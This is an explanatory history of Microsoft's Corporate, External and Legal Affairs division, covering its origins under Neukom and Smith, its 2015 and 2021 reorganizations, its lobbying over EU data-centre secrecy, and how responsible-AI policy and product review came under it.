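# Microsoft's Corporate, External and Legal Affairs division: its history, its structure and how it came to handle AI policy

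## From legal department to CELA: the change of 2015

Corporate, External and Legal Affairs (CELA) is the Microsoft division that includes the company's lawyers, lobbyists, and privacy and digital safety staff, and runs its charitable giving. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, leads it. The division took its present name in late 2015. It was previously Legal and Corporate Affairs (LCA), a legal department that had been taking on other duties for decades.

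The lawyers in an in-house legal department work for the company itself. They negotiate contracts, manage patents and licences, defend lawsuits and advise engineers on whether a product complies with the law. One LCA group of more than 200 attorneys and other professionals did this for Microsoft's engineering, marketing and research teams, according to Worth's *Horacio Gutiérrez*, a profile of the lawyer who ran it. The department also handled employment matters. In *Human Resources Law Expert Joins Microsoft Legal Team* (2011), Smith announced a new post to oversee employment and benefits law, the migration of staff between countries, and employee investigations.

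A general counsel is a company's senior lawyer, and a chief legal officer is the executive responsible for all of its legal work. In many companies one person holds both roles, but Microsoft separated them in November 2015, when Horacio Gutierrez became general counsel and continued to report to Smith, the chief legal officer. Gutierrez soon left to become general counsel of the music service Spotify, where he was the top legal officer, as GeekWire reported in *Spotify hires Microsoft general counsel Horacio Gutierrez top lawyer*. Microsoft then left its own general counsel post empty for about two years, according to General Counsel News' *Microsoft Names First General Counsel in Two Years*. That would have been difficult if the general counsel had been in charge of the company's legal work. The lawyer who eventually filled the post also reported to Smith.

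### Neukom, Smith and the antitrust cases

William Neukom built the department. He was a partner at the Seattle law firm of Bill Gates's father when he began advising the young company, in 1978 according to Stanford Magazine's *Microsoft's First General Counsel Had a Signature Style* (2025) and in 1979 according to Microsoft. He joined the staff in 1985 as its first general counsel. By the time he announced his departure in November 2001, he led almost 600 people, only about a third of them attorneys. In its press release on his departure, Microsoft (2001) described their work as legal, intellectual property, government affairs and community giving. The department's name already covered more than law, since Microsoft's list of officers from Neukom's years gives his title as senior vice president for "Law and Corporate Affairs".

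Neukom wanted the lawyers to keep some distance from the colleagues they ate lunch and played softball with. The lawyers' job was to tell executives "what they needed to know — not what they wanted to hear from us", he recalled in an oral history that GeekWire quoted in *Bill Neukom, 1941-2025* (2025).

Much of what executives needed to know concerned antitrust, the law against the abuse of market power. Neukom led the response to a first round of complaints from the US Federal Trade Commission, the US Justice Department and the European Union, which ended in 1994 with a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement. In 1998 the United States sued again, this time over Microsoft's bundling of the Internet Explorer browser with Windows. Neukom maintained that Microsoft had done nothing wrong and fought the government's attempt to break it up. He told eWeek that management had deliberately left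 the worst of the litigation to law and corporate affairs so that everyone else could keep making software. Microsoft reached a settlement in 2001 and was not broken up.

Smith worked in Europe before he got the top job. He had been a partner at the law firm Covington & Burling, in Washington and then London, working on antitrust, intellectual property and dealings with governments. He joined Microsoft in 1993 (one newspaper fact box gives 1992, but the company's own documents all give 1993) and ran its European law and corporate affairs team from Paris until 1996. For the next five years he was deputy general counsel for worldwide sales, and also managed all of Microsoft's competition law, litigation and government affairs outside the United States.

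*General Counsel Brad Smith's influence grows beyond Microsoft* (The New York Times, 2014) reports that when Smith interviewed for general counsel in 2001, he showed Gates and the other executives a single slide with the message that Microsoft needed to make peace with its foes. The article credits the change of legal stance with softening the company's reputation as a bully. Some of that credit belongs to the previous legal leadership, because by the day Microsoft announced Smith's appointment, it had a tentative settlement with the Justice Department and nine states, and another that would resolve more than 100 class actions over pricing. Smith still had to handle new antitrust fights in Europe and with private companies. *Meet Microsoft's new president*, a Fortune profile (Nusca, 2015), reports that Microsoft had settled most of its legal battles by 2005.

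Sources disagree on when Smith became general counsel. Microsoft's annual report, under *Item 4. Submission of Matters to a Vote of Security Holders* (2003), and Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Appoints Brad Smith as President, Chief Legal Officer* (2015) give November 2001, while Nusca and The New York Times give 2002. The dates differ because the handover took several months. Steve Ballmer, then chief executive, named Smith in November 2001, but Smith was to take over daily management only in early 2002, and Neukom was to stay through July. Microsoft (2002) still called Smith the "incoming General Counsel" in a 10 June 2002 press release about another lawyer's promotion.

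That other lawyer was Mary Snapp, who later took over the company's philanthropy. In 2002 her product lawyers took on much of the responsibility for making sure Microsoft obeyed the new antitrust decree. Legal staff now helped run a long compliance programme inside the business as well as arguing cases in court. Smith came to treat this as the division's formative experience. When he reorganized the division two decades later, he told his staff in *GC Microsoft Reorganization Memo* (Smith, 2021) that the company would rather adapt to regulation than fight it, partly because it had spent twenty years adapting Windows to antitrust rules.

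### What Legal and Corporate Affairs already covered

By 2015 LCA had staff in 55 countries. Nusca listed their work as legal affairs, the patent portfolio and its licensing, government affairs, public policy, and corporate citizenship and social responsibility. John Frank, Smith's chief of staff, oversaw several smaller teams, including law enforcement and national security, competition law, and privacy compliance, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals (*John Frank*).

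By then Smith was doing a lot of work that no court required. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, revealed how the government collected data from online services. Smith called his counterpart at Google, a bitter rival, to propose working together, and in January 2014 the two companies and other technology companies reached a deal with the Obama administration. He also helped organize a dinner of general counsels in Palo Alto that led to a lobbying coalition, Reform Government Surveillance. That spring, officials in Berlin pressed him about a New York judge's ruling that would give the US government a customer's email stored in Ireland. One of them said that unless the ruling was reversed, Germany would never keep its data in an American company's cloud. Microsoft challenged the ruling. The New York Times called Smith a de facto ambassador for the industry more than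 a year before his title reflected that role.

In September 2014, LCA also absorbed part of Trustworthy Computing, the central team behind an initiative that Gates had launched in 2002 to make Microsoft's products more secure, private and reliable. The company split up the team during a programme of 18,000 job cuts. In a report that survives as MacSurfer's *Microsoft reorgs its Trustworthy Computing group; cuts some staff*, a spokesperson said that the engineers would go to Cloud and Enterprise, an engineering division, and the policy staff to LCA. *How Reorganization Might Change Microsoft's Security Strategy* (Lemos, 2014) described LCA's share as the privacy-focused part of the group.

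Scott Charney, who headed Trustworthy Computing, gave a less exact account in Microsoft's *Looking Forward* (2014). He wrote that the privacy functions were going to "the appropriate engineering and legal policy organizations", so some of the privacy staff probably went to engineering groups. Charney moved to Cloud and Enterprise with the security side. Some security experts worried that Microsoft was losing interest in security. Charney answered that he had designed the change himself and that it would let the company make decisions faster, including when it dealt with regulators.

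### Nadella's email of 11 September 2015

Smith's title and the department's name still had not changed in June 2015, when Microsoft (2015) announced a reshuffle of its engineering teams and listed him among its 12 senior leaders as "Executive Vice President and General Counsel, Legal and Corporate Affairs".

On 11 September, Satya Nadella, who had succeeded Ballmer as chief executive, named Smith president and chief legal officer in an email to all employees, which GeekWire (2015) printed in full. Microsoft had not had a company-wide president since Rick Belluzzo left the post in 2002. Nadella said he made the change because Smith's "accountabilities extend beyond that of the General Counsel role", which had been true for the previous two years. He wanted Smith to do more to strengthen the company's outside relationships and to represent it in public.

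Nadella also gave Smith five issues "to start": privacy, security, accessibility (making products usable by people with disabilities), environmental sustainability and digital inclusion (getting technology to people who lack it). Only privacy and security were obviously connected to Smith's legal work, but Nadella described all five as important to Microsoft's mission and reputation.

It is harder to judge how much power came with them. Legal Business' *Microsoft general counsel promoted to president and chief legal officer* reported that Smith would manage employees outside the legal division from then on. Nadella's email was more modest, saying that Smith would "partner with others" in the senior leadership team to lead the work, and that he, Nadella and other members of that team would decide in the coming weeks how to organize it. Nadella did not move any teams in the email, but he arranged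 for Smith's deputies to take over more of the daily legal work to free "a portion" of Smith's time. The Law Gazette noted that Smith also remained general counsel for the time being.

### The new name

Microsoft reorganized the department eight weeks later, though GeekWire had expected no further shake-up. The fullest publicly available account is a short item that OnMSFT, a news site about Microsoft, published on 7 November 2015. According to the item, the department was now called Corporate, External and Legal Affairs, with Gutierrez as general counsel. Snapp became corporate vice president for philanthropy, and Frank took charge of government affairs for the European Union. John Seethoff replaced Smith as corporate secretary, the officer who handles a company's board business and formal records. Trustworthy Computing would now report directly to Smith.

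The OnMSFT item needs checking because it calls Snapp the company's first female president, a post she never held. She joined in 1988 as its first female attorney, according to Seattle24x7's *New Head of Microsoft Philanthropies Was Company's First Female Attorney*, and OnMSFT's writer probably garbled that.

Other sources support most of the remaining details. GeekWire confirmed that Gutierrez became general counsel in November as part of a series of changes in the legal department, and that he still reported to Smith. Maleske (2015), in *The Top In-House Hires Of November*, a round-up for the legal news service Law360, described many better titles at Microsoft "to support a whole new law department structure". According to Frank's official biography, *John Frank* (United Nations), he led the Brussels team from November 2015. Smith announced Snapp's new job the following month.

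The claim about Trustworthy Computing is the weakest because it rests on OnMSFT alone. It is also ambiguous. The policy staff had reported up to Smith since 2014, so the claim would describe a change only if it referred to Charney's security team, which had moved to engineering. If so, Smith gained the other half of the group within 14 months of getting the first. That is plausible, since security was now one of his five issues and a customer security team was part of CELA by 2021.

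A company spokesperson told OnMSFT that the changes belonged to a "broader initiative" to put more weight on privacy, security and relationships with the outside world, above all with governments, universities and nonprofits. This is close to what Nadella had written in September, and the word "External" in the new name probably comes from the same idea. Neukom's department had already handled dealings with governments before 2001, and Smith had been negotiating with Washington and Berlin for years. Giving to nonprofits was just as old. Of the three groups, only universities are missing from the earlier descriptions of LCA's work.

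Frank's move shows how little the work itself changed. He had started at Microsoft in Paris in 1994, dealing with the European Commission on competition law. Smith was now sending him back to European politics, but in a more senior position, after Frank had served as his chief of staff.

The larger change was in the role of the department's head. Until September 2015, Smith led it as the company's senior lawyer and also oversaw its political and charitable work. By November he was the company's president, with a general counsel under him to handle the law, and he had an open-ended list of public issues to take up, including ones that had not begun as legal problems.

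### Microsoft Philanthropies

On 15 December 2015, Smith announced Microsoft Philanthropies, a new organization for the company's giving, in *Microsoft deepens longstanding commitment to philanthropy with expanded vision, new organization*. He put Snapp in charge, reporting directly to him, with Lori Forte Harnick as chief operating officer. He wrote that the benefits of technology were not reaching people held back by poverty, poor schooling, disability or remoteness. The new organization would therefore put money, software and employees' technical skills into digital inclusion, the last of the five issues on Nadella's list.

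Much of this was existing work under a new name. Smith wrote that the organization would build on more than 30 years of giving and that he would expand an existing team. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Microsoft Restyles Philanthropy Unit Under New Name and Leader* (2015) described it as a renamed unit that would oversee the current donation and employee volunteering programmes and look for new ones. Microsoft had already committed the most concrete sum in Smith's post, $75 million over three years for computer science education. The scale was not new either. According to Seattle24x7, the company had given away more than $1 billion in the previous fiscal year, of which nearly $950 million was in kind and less than $120 million was cash.

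Smith tied Microsoft's giving more closely to the rest of his division. *Microsoft Refines Giving Strategy*, published by Global Washington, an association of nonprofits, described the purpose as aligning the company's giving with its core business mission. Smith also planned to extend Microsoft's public advocacy, which had concentrated on education, to digital inclusion and the needs of displaced and remote communities. The philanthropy staff would campaign on some of the same issues that his government affairs staff raised with ministers and legislators.

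## The 2021 reorganization and what each team does

On 29 June 2021, Smith sent CELA's staff a nine-page memo announcing the division's largest expansion since 2010 and, by his account, its biggest reorganization in 20 years. He called the plan "CELA 2025" because it ran to the middle of the decade. He and the division's senior leaders had worked on it for three months, consulting people elsewhere in Microsoft and in governments, businesses, universities and nonprofits. The memo is the fullest public account of the division's structure. Smith probably expected outsiders to read his reasons, since the news site Axios published an interview with him about the plan the same day.

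### Why Smith wanted a bigger division

Smith's memo included a map of the countries that were considering new technology laws, which covered most of the globe, according to Axios' *Microsoft to grow legal team amid global tech regulation*. He expected laws on competition, privacy, cybersecurity, responsible AI (Microsoft's name for its efforts to keep AI systems safe, fair and accountable), digital safety, telecommunications, trade, consumer protection and accessibility, with environmental rules to follow by the middle of the decade.

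He thought governments had good reasons to regulate the technology industry. They worried about its power and its effects on inequality and democracy, and some wanted more national control over technology. Cars, aircraft, food and medicines already had regulators, and it struck him that digital technology had gone so long without them. He told Axios that the 2020s would bring to technology "what the 1930s brought to financial services".

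Smith's main example of how Microsoft would adapt to such laws, rather than fight them, was its announcement a few days earlier that Windows 11 would have a second store for Android apps, supported by Amazon. Developers could also use their own payment systems and keep all of their revenue. A committee of the US House of Representatives passed antitrust bills for the technology industry the same day, which Smith called a coincidence. In Axios' *Get ready for years of new tech regulations* (2021), he also gave an older example, Microsoft's decision to apply the protections of the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, worldwide.

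Adapting was easier for Microsoft than for its rivals. GeekWire noted that the sponsor of one of the House bills had said the bill was about Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. Before the memo, David Yoffie, a Harvard Business School professor, had told GeekWire that Microsoft's good citizenship came partly from seeing "the weakness of their peers" and a chance to exploit it. But Smith did not expect Microsoft to escape the new laws. He liked to tell his staff that Congress did not exempt its favorite companies from the banking laws of the 1930s.

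Smith gave CELA three priorities: keeping the public's trust while adapting to regulation, helping to build technology for customers' particular needs, and using technology to address large social problems such as climate change. To explain the second priority, he borrowed a distinction from Nadella. Cloud computing and office software are "factors of production", which customers use to make their own products. App stores, search engines, social media feeds and online marketplaces are "factors of distribution", which match supply with demand. Smith wrote that Microsoft had businesses of both kinds but concentrated on production. The distinction was convenient for Microsoft in 2021, because much of what legislators were attacking was distribution.

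It also affected the lawyers' work. Customers increasingly wanted systems designed for them, and each design raised its own questions about intellectual property, data, privacy and the rules of the customer's industry. Smith also expected many of the new laws to apply to the companies that used Microsoft's technology. A retailer using facial recognition, for example, would have to comply with laws on AI.

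Smith told Axios that CELA would grow by 20% in the fiscal year starting on 1 July and would keep hiring afterwards, because this work required more people than the company could recruit in one year. GeekWire put the division's staff at 1,600, so 20% meant about 320 more. Microsoft wanted to build up the expertise before the laws passed, so that it could comply on the day they took effect.

### The teams

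The table shows the teams as Smith described them in the memo.

| Team | Leader in 2021 | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and Regulatory Affairs | Julie Brill | Privacy, responsible AI, digital safety, accessibility compliance and the coordination of regulatory work |
| Customer Security and Trust | Tom Burt | Protecting customers from state-backed attacks and ransomware, government access to data, telecommunications rules |
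| Customer Experience and Policy | Lisa Tanzi | Legal support for engineering, sales and marketing, including teams in 54 countries |
| Corporate Legal Affairs | Hossein Nowbar | Intellectual property, litigation, compliance and competition law; legal support for personnel, finance and business development |
| Environmental Sustainability | Lucas Joppa | Microsoft's work on climate and the environment |
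| Microsoft Philanthropies | Kate Behncken | Donations, employee giving, training in digital skills, sales and support for nonprofits |
| Technology and Corporate Responsibility | Teresa Hutson | Broadband, accessibility, university relations, racial equity and justice reform, protection of democracy, support for journalism |
| US Government Affairs | Fred Humphries | Dealings with government in the United States |
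| European Government Affairs | Casper Klynge | Dealings with governments and EU institutions in Europe |
| UN and International Organizations Affairs | John Frank | Dealings with the United Nations and similar bodies |
| Public Affairs | Steve Clayton | Explaining the division's work to the press and public |
| Data Science | John Kahan | Data analysis for the division's priorities |

Harvard Law School's online copy of the memo lacks the appendix in which Smith described each team in detail, so the work of the government affairs and data science teams is less clear than that of the others.

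Smith put most of the regulatory work under Brill and Burt so that the division could respond faster. Brill, already Microsoft's chief privacy officer, had served on the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law. Her team took over responsible AI from Technology and Corporate Responsibility, as well as digital safety, meaning work against illegal and harmful content and conduct on Microsoft's services. It handed work on telecommunications rules to Burt's team. Accessibility was now split between Brill's team, which handled the legal requirements, and Hutson's, which ran the wider programme to make technology available to more people.

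Smith kept direct control of the three government affairs teams in the table. He called them "three of our government affairs teams", so there were others. The field staff under Tanzi probably dealt with governments in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Microsoft also paid Covington & Burling, Smith's old law firm, $200,000 for federal lobbying in 2020, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s Legal Group Reshuffling Creates New In-House Roles* (2021).

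Clayton came from the leadership team of Frank Shaw, Microsoft's head of communications, whose department was still outside CELA. Smith wanted Clayton and Shaw to work closely together.

### Two general counsels

Dev Stahlkopf, the general counsel, was leaving to become the top lawyer at Cisco. Smith split her post in two and promoted Tanzi and Nowbar. Law360's *Microsoft Reorganizes Legal Dept. To Face New Challenges* reported that the change followed months of planning, so it was probably more than a quick response to her departure.

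Smith attributed the reorganization to a change in how Microsoft served its customers. Engineers and sales staff were now designing systems together for particular customers, so he wanted the lawyers who supported them to work together too. Tanzi's new team combined the legal groups for engineering and sales. Nowbar's combined the groups that looked after the company itself, defending it in court and managing its patents. Some matters would still need both teams. A competition complaint about Windows, for example, would need Nowbar's antitrust specialists and the lawyers under Tanzi who knew the product.

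Tanzi and Nowbar had both been at Microsoft for more than 20 years. Tanzi had been a lawyer for nearly every engineering area and had spent the previous three years running the global sales and policy team. Nowbar had been the senior lawyer for Cloud + AI, the company's biggest engineering group, and Smith expected that experience to help the corporate lawyers.

Smith did not explain why both of them needed the title of general counsel. Part of the reason may have been to keep them at Microsoft. He noted in the memo that earlier Microsoft lawyers had left to run the legal departments of Spotify, Workday and ByteDance, and Bloomberg Law listed other recent departures to TikTok, Facebook and Salesforce. A second general counsel post gave him one more senior job to offer. Both general counsels reported to Smith, who remained chief legal officer.

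### Why lawyers handle security and access to data

Microsoft says it has more than 34,000 full-time security engineers, many times the number of people in CELA. Burt's team handled the parts of security that depend on courts and governments, starting with government demands for customers' data.

A government needs a warrant or court order to get the content of a customer's emails from Microsoft, and a subpoena to get lesser records such as subscriber details. Microsoft's legal compliance staff check each demand, reject invalid ones and hand over only the data specified. Microsoft receives more than 55,000 demands from law enforcement in an average year, affecting about 160,000 accounts, according to its report for the second half of 2025.

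Many US demands come with a secrecy order, which forbids the company to tell the customer. The day after Smith's memo, Burt testified about these orders to the House Judiciary Committee. Federal law enforcement had sent Microsoft 2,400 to 3,500 of them a year since 2016, according to Burt in *The need for legislative reform on secrecy orders*. Microsoft had challenged some, including one where the account holder was the victim of the crime under investigation. After Microsoft sued in 2016 over orders with no end date, the Justice Department issued guidance meant to limit them to one year, but the company kept receiving indefinite orders. Burt therefore asked Congress to set a limit, such as 90 days, that a judge could extend.

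His testimony shows why the work belonged in CELA, where the same team received the demands, had some of them challenged in court and used the results to argue for a change in the law. Burt accepted some secrecy, but he wanted judges to approve a secrecy order only on the facts of the particular case.

Microsoft also goes to court against hackers. Its Digital Crimes Unit, a group of investigators, engineers and lawyers formed in 2008, looks for the internet domains that criminals use to control infected computers. Richard Boscovich, a former federal prosecutor who leads the unit's legal strategy, reasoned in an interview with Microsoft that registering a domain is like leasing property, so a court can order its seizure if someone uses it to do harm. In an emergency, the court can act without warning the owner, who would otherwise move the operation elsewhere.

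State-backed hackers registered new domains faster than Microsoft could get new court orders, so the unit asked judges to appoint a court monitor, who continues to oversee a case after it closes. When investigators find a domain that meets criteria agreed in advance, they can get a telephone hearing with the monitor within 24 to 48 hours. If malware contains Microsoft's programming interfaces, Boscovich's team can also send an American hosting company a copyright takedown notice.

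According to Microsoft's *Digital Crimes Unit* (2021), a page the company has since updated, the unit seized 453 domains in 2024 and contributed to 85 arrests. It is harder to know how much crime the seizures prevented, since hackers can register new domains. The unit also gives policymakers evidence from its cases to support Microsoft's positions.

### A charity arm with customers

Microsoft Philanthropies donates money and software, but it also contains a business, Technology for Social Impact, which sells to nonprofits. In CRN's *Why Now's The Time To Tap Into The 'Partner Momentum' Around Nonprofits*, Erik Arnold of Microsoft described the earlier arrangements for nonprofits as "all over the place". One nonprofit might get an education discount, another might get a government discount, a third might pay full price, and a fourth might get a donation because it knew someone at the company.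 When Microsoft announced the new group, it cited a survey in which nearly half of nonprofits said their technology was barely keeping up.

The group offers nonprofits grants and discounts on cloud services. Justin Spelhaug of Microsoft told the brand consultant Simon Mainwaring that the group combined engineering, sales, business development and philanthropy under one leadership. He said it had its own profit-and-loss accounts so that it could reinvest any extra profit.

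Smith wrote in his memo that Microsoft reinvested the growth in the group's contribution margin, which is sales revenue minus the direct costs of making the sales, so it could keep the existing margin. Some of the growth went to donations and some to expanding the group itself, which paid for more selling. Microsoft has since listed affordable housing, job skills and technology donations among the uses of the extra revenue. Smith gave no sums, so his memo doesn't show how much of the growth reached charities.

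### What CELA left to the engineers

Even with 320 more people, CELA could not have made all of Microsoft's products comply with the laws Smith expected. He wanted its teams to deal with regulators and coordinate the response across the company, while engineering and other teams took "direct responsibility for huge amounts of work".

If a new privacy law passed, for instance, Brill's staff would discuss the rules with the regulator and work with other lawyers to determine what the law required of Microsoft. Engineers would then have to change how the products stored or deleted data. The new regulatory governance role in Brill's team was presumably meant to track this work, though Smith did not describe it further.

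The arrangement makes sense because lawyers cannot rewrite software such as Windows, and engineers know their own systems best. But it made CELA answerable to regulators for work that other divisions had to do. Smith promised "strong governance models" to deal with this, but he did not explain who would have the final say if a product team wanted to release something before the lawyers were satisfied.

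### The data centre secrecy clause

Microsoft's conduct in Brussels three years later is a good test of Smith's promise to adapt. In 2023 the European Union revised its Energy Efficiency Directive to make data centres report figures such as their energy and water use. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafted the detailed rules and in December 2023 proposed publishing the data "in aggregated form", as totals covering many sites.

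Early in 2024, Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, each proposed the same new article to classify all information about individual data centres as confidential. The Commission adopted the article almost word for word in March 2024, according to *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026). The article binds national governments as well as the Commission, and treats the information as "affecting the commercial interests of operators and owners of data centres".

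The purpose was to block freedom of information requests. Microsoft had warned the Commission that campaign groups could use them to obtain the raw data, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*. AlgorithmWatch is itself a campaign group, but it printed Microsoft's proposal beside the final text, and the two are nearly identical. It also pointed out that the directive had, as a rule, required data centres above 500 kilowatts to publish their data, with an exception for trade secrets. The new article extended that exception to all information about individual sites.

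The Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. The proposal did include a plan to publish only totals, but the article went further. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the article could breach EU transparency rules, particularly those under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information.

A Microsoft spokesperson replied that the company supported greater transparency about data centres and had ambitious environmental goals for 2030. "We are taking further steps to increase openness, while protecting confidential business information," the spokesperson said. The statement did not address Microsoft's part in writing the article.

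Smith wrote in 2021 that Microsoft would sometimes disagree with proposals and that the risks of regulation deserved a fair hearing. Lobbying over a draft is compatible with that, but getting the public's access to information removed is much harder to reconcile with his first priority, earning the public's trust. Microsoft also tried to narrow European law when it told EU governments that the AI Act needed no specific section on general-purpose AI, as PYMNTS reported. Two cases are not enough to establish how often Microsoft fights regulation, but they show that its way of adapting included trying to weaken rules before they took effect.

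In May 2026, members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to scrap the article, as reported in Investigate Europe's *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*. In September, the Dutch newsroom Lighthouse Reports filed a complaint under the Aarhus Convention, according to Stanciuc's *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use* (2026). That month the Commission announced a label that will grade data centres from A to G, starting in summer 2027, but Lighthouse objected that the label would still hide each site's total consumption.

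Microsoft publishes figures for its data centres in Italy. Its *EU Energy Efficiency Datacenter Disclosure* explains that Italian rules require this.

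## How AI policy came into the division

In March 2018, Nadella told staff that Smith and Harry Shum, who ran the company's AI and research group, would lead a new AI ethics committee called Aether, short for AI and Ethics in Engineering and Research. The memo announcing it was mostly about reorganizing the engineering teams.

The committee had to deal with both legal and ethical problems, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Takes Spotlight Off Windows in AI-Focused Reorg*. Nadella gave examples from both leaders' fields. Tools for detecting bias in AI systems were a job for Shum's researchers, while new GDPR requirements also needed lawyers.

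Aether was an advisory committee, so the Office of Responsible AI took on the job of turning its advice into company rules and checking that engineers followed them. Natasha Crampton, who founded the office, had been Aether's lead counsel, according to the UN Global Compact's *Natasha Crampton*.

The office probably dates from 2019. Asia Tech x Singapore's *Natasha Crampton* dates the start of Crampton's job as chief responsible AI officer to that year. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) gives the same year for the first version of the Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rulebook for AI, and for its first reviews of "sensitive uses", the projects most likely to harm people.

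### From a social cause to a compliance job

Smith moved responsible AI from CELA's team for societal issues to Julie Brill's privacy team in June 2021. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act two months earlier, so AI was about to be regulated, as privacy already was. Privacy staff had a method for working under regulation, because European law required companies to assess risky uses of personal data before starting them, keep records and answer to a regulator. Responsible AI staff work in a similar way, with an impact assessment for every AI project. Microsoft was already reviewing sensitive uses of AI in 2019, so the move didn't create this approach, but it put the responsible AI office under a former regulator.

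It also put the office under Brill, whose job included policy. She oversaw responsible AI and directed Microsoft's global advocacy on data policy, according to Competition Policy International's *Julie Brill*.

By June 2025 Teresa Hutson led a larger Trusted Technology Group, and she and Crampton signed *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (Hutson and Crampton, 2025). Microsoft's *Building trusted and trustworthy technology* lists the Office of Responsible AI under Trusted Technology, alongside privacy, digital safety, accessibility, human rights, supply chain integrity and a programme for protecting democracy called Tech for Society. The group seems to have combined much of what Brill's and Hutson's teams did in 2021.

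The office was still in CELA in 2025, according to two Microsoft job advertisements from that year, one of them for a lawyer (Microsoft's *Assistant General Counsel, Responsible AI* (2025)). A third advertisement, *Assistant General Counsel, Responsible Business Practices*, lists Tech for Society as part of CELA too, so the whole Trusted Technology Group is probably in the division. The group still existed in October 2026, when Jenny Lay-Flurrie signed a post as its vice president, and Crampton still had her title that September, according to the list of posts in Microsoft's *Responsible AI*.

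Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, an account of how the company's own IT department applies the rules, instead says the office reports "into the Microsoft Board of Directors". The 2026 transparency report says only that responsible AI leaders "regularly engage" with the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. The office most likely falls under CELA's management and briefs the board.

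### Who writes the rules

The office sets internal AI policy, reviews projects and helps to shape new laws, according to Microsoft's job posting *Senior Program Manager, Responsible AI*. CELA shares all three jobs with other parts of Microsoft, though its share varies from job to job.

The division has the most control over Microsoft's internal AI rules. Its Office of Responsible AI created the Responsible AI Standard, which turns the company's six AI principles (fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability) into requirements for every AI project.

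More than 80 Microsoft employees from over 30 teams in research, engineering, policy and security helped rewrite the Standard in the year to mid-2026. The new version has one chapter for developing AI and another for deploying it, including AI bought from other companies. Some requirements apply to every system and others only in particular situations. For example, staff working on chatbots that remember their users must take steps to keep the software from seeming human, and must set limits that help users avoid emotional entanglement.

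Engineers have also started to write their own rules. In September 2026 Microsoft AI, the part of the company that builds its MAI models, asked for public comments on a draft code of conduct for the models in *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the 37-page draft concentrates on human control over superintelligence and will guide the development of models from 2027. CELA may have contributed to the draft. Microsoft AI expects its own responsible AI staff to work closely with Crampton's office and the rest of CELA, according to its *Technical Program Manager Responsible AI*.

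### How Microsoft reviews a product

The product groups do most of the reviewing. A team that wants to build an AI system first registers it in an internal tool, describes it and names a "responsible AI champion" to review it. Champions are employees in each product group who know the Standard and check their colleagues' impact assessments.

Before release, the team completes a second, much more thorough assessment. The team must document what data the system will use, what harm it could do and how they have reduced that risk. If the project involves generative AI or a sensitive use, experts from Crampton's office, security, privacy and other teams also review it.

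A use counts as sensitive if it could seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft's examples are systems that decide who gets health care first, safety alerts in factories, and computer vision in public spaces that could discourage people from assembling.

The office's sensitive uses team has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, over 450 of them between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30% of the recent cases involved AI agents or similar systems that act with some autonomy, and nearly 30% involved custom systems for particular customers. Over the same 12 months, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release.

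These figures count reviews and don't show how often anyone rejected a project. In principle, a project can launch only after it meets every requirement. But Microsoft describes the office's work on sensitive uses as "guidance" to product teams, a weaker word than "approval".

The reviewers also depend on technical evidence from other people. A lawyer in CELA can decide what a team must prove, but she needs engineers and researchers to judge whether the evidence is sound. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. Microsoft Research works on how to measure risks, and its researchers have found that some common ways of testing AI safety give unreliable results.

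The Responsible AI Council sits above all of them. Smith leads it with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, a pairing of lawyer and technologist like the one Nadella had chosen for Aether. The council was in place by May 2023, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023). Its members are corporate vice presidents from every area of the business, and it holds quarterly oversight meetings. Disputes that the office and a product team can't settle presumably go to the council.

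### The EU AI Act inside Microsoft

The EU AI Act is the best case for following all three jobs at once, though nearly all of the evidence comes from Microsoft.

Microsoft wrote in *A Balancing Act* (2021), a post about regulating AI in Europe, that it had long supported the goal of a regulatory framework. The final law is broader than the company wanted, as it includes the section on general-purpose AI that Microsoft had opposed. One of Microsoft's European policy teams covered AI as well as privacy, digital safety and competition, according to *Cornelia Kutterer*, an undated biography from the Global Solutions Initiative.

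Microsoft was already using the draft EU AI Act while its lobbyists were arguing about it. Crampton wrote that the company had drafted the Responsible AI Standard "with an early version of the EU AI Act in mind". She must have meant the Standard's 2022 edition, because the first edition predated the Commission's proposal. Smith had promised this kind of early preparation in 2021.

Crampton described what happened next in *Innovating in line with the European Union’s AI Act*, which Microsoft published on 15 January 2025. The Act's first important deadline was 2 February, when it began to ban some uses of AI, such as emotion recognition in schools and workplaces, with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide revenue.

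Working groups of AI governance, engineering, legal and public policy staff had spent months comparing the final law with Microsoft's own rules. They wrote questions to find out whether a system might involve a banned practice, and sent them to engineering teams through the internal tool. Experts read the answers and followed up with the teams whose systems needed further review. The questions stayed in the tool, so anyone starting a new AI system now has to answer them.

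Microsoft then put the bans into its company-wide Restricted Use Policy, a list of AI systems that its staff may not develop, deploy or market. Employees must consult it before developing or deploying an AI system, according to Microsoft's *Innovate with AI while complying with the EU AI Act*. The company also changed its contracts, and its code of conduct for customers who use generative AI now expressly forbids social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personal traits in ways that lead to unfair treatment.

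The last step, in which internal rules change products, is the hardest to trace. Crampton wrote that the review would identify systems that needed new documentation or technical changes, but she did not name any that Microsoft had altered or withdrawn. Perhaps few needed it, since most of the banned uses are far from what Microsoft sells, and a customer is more likely than Microsoft to build a social scoring system.

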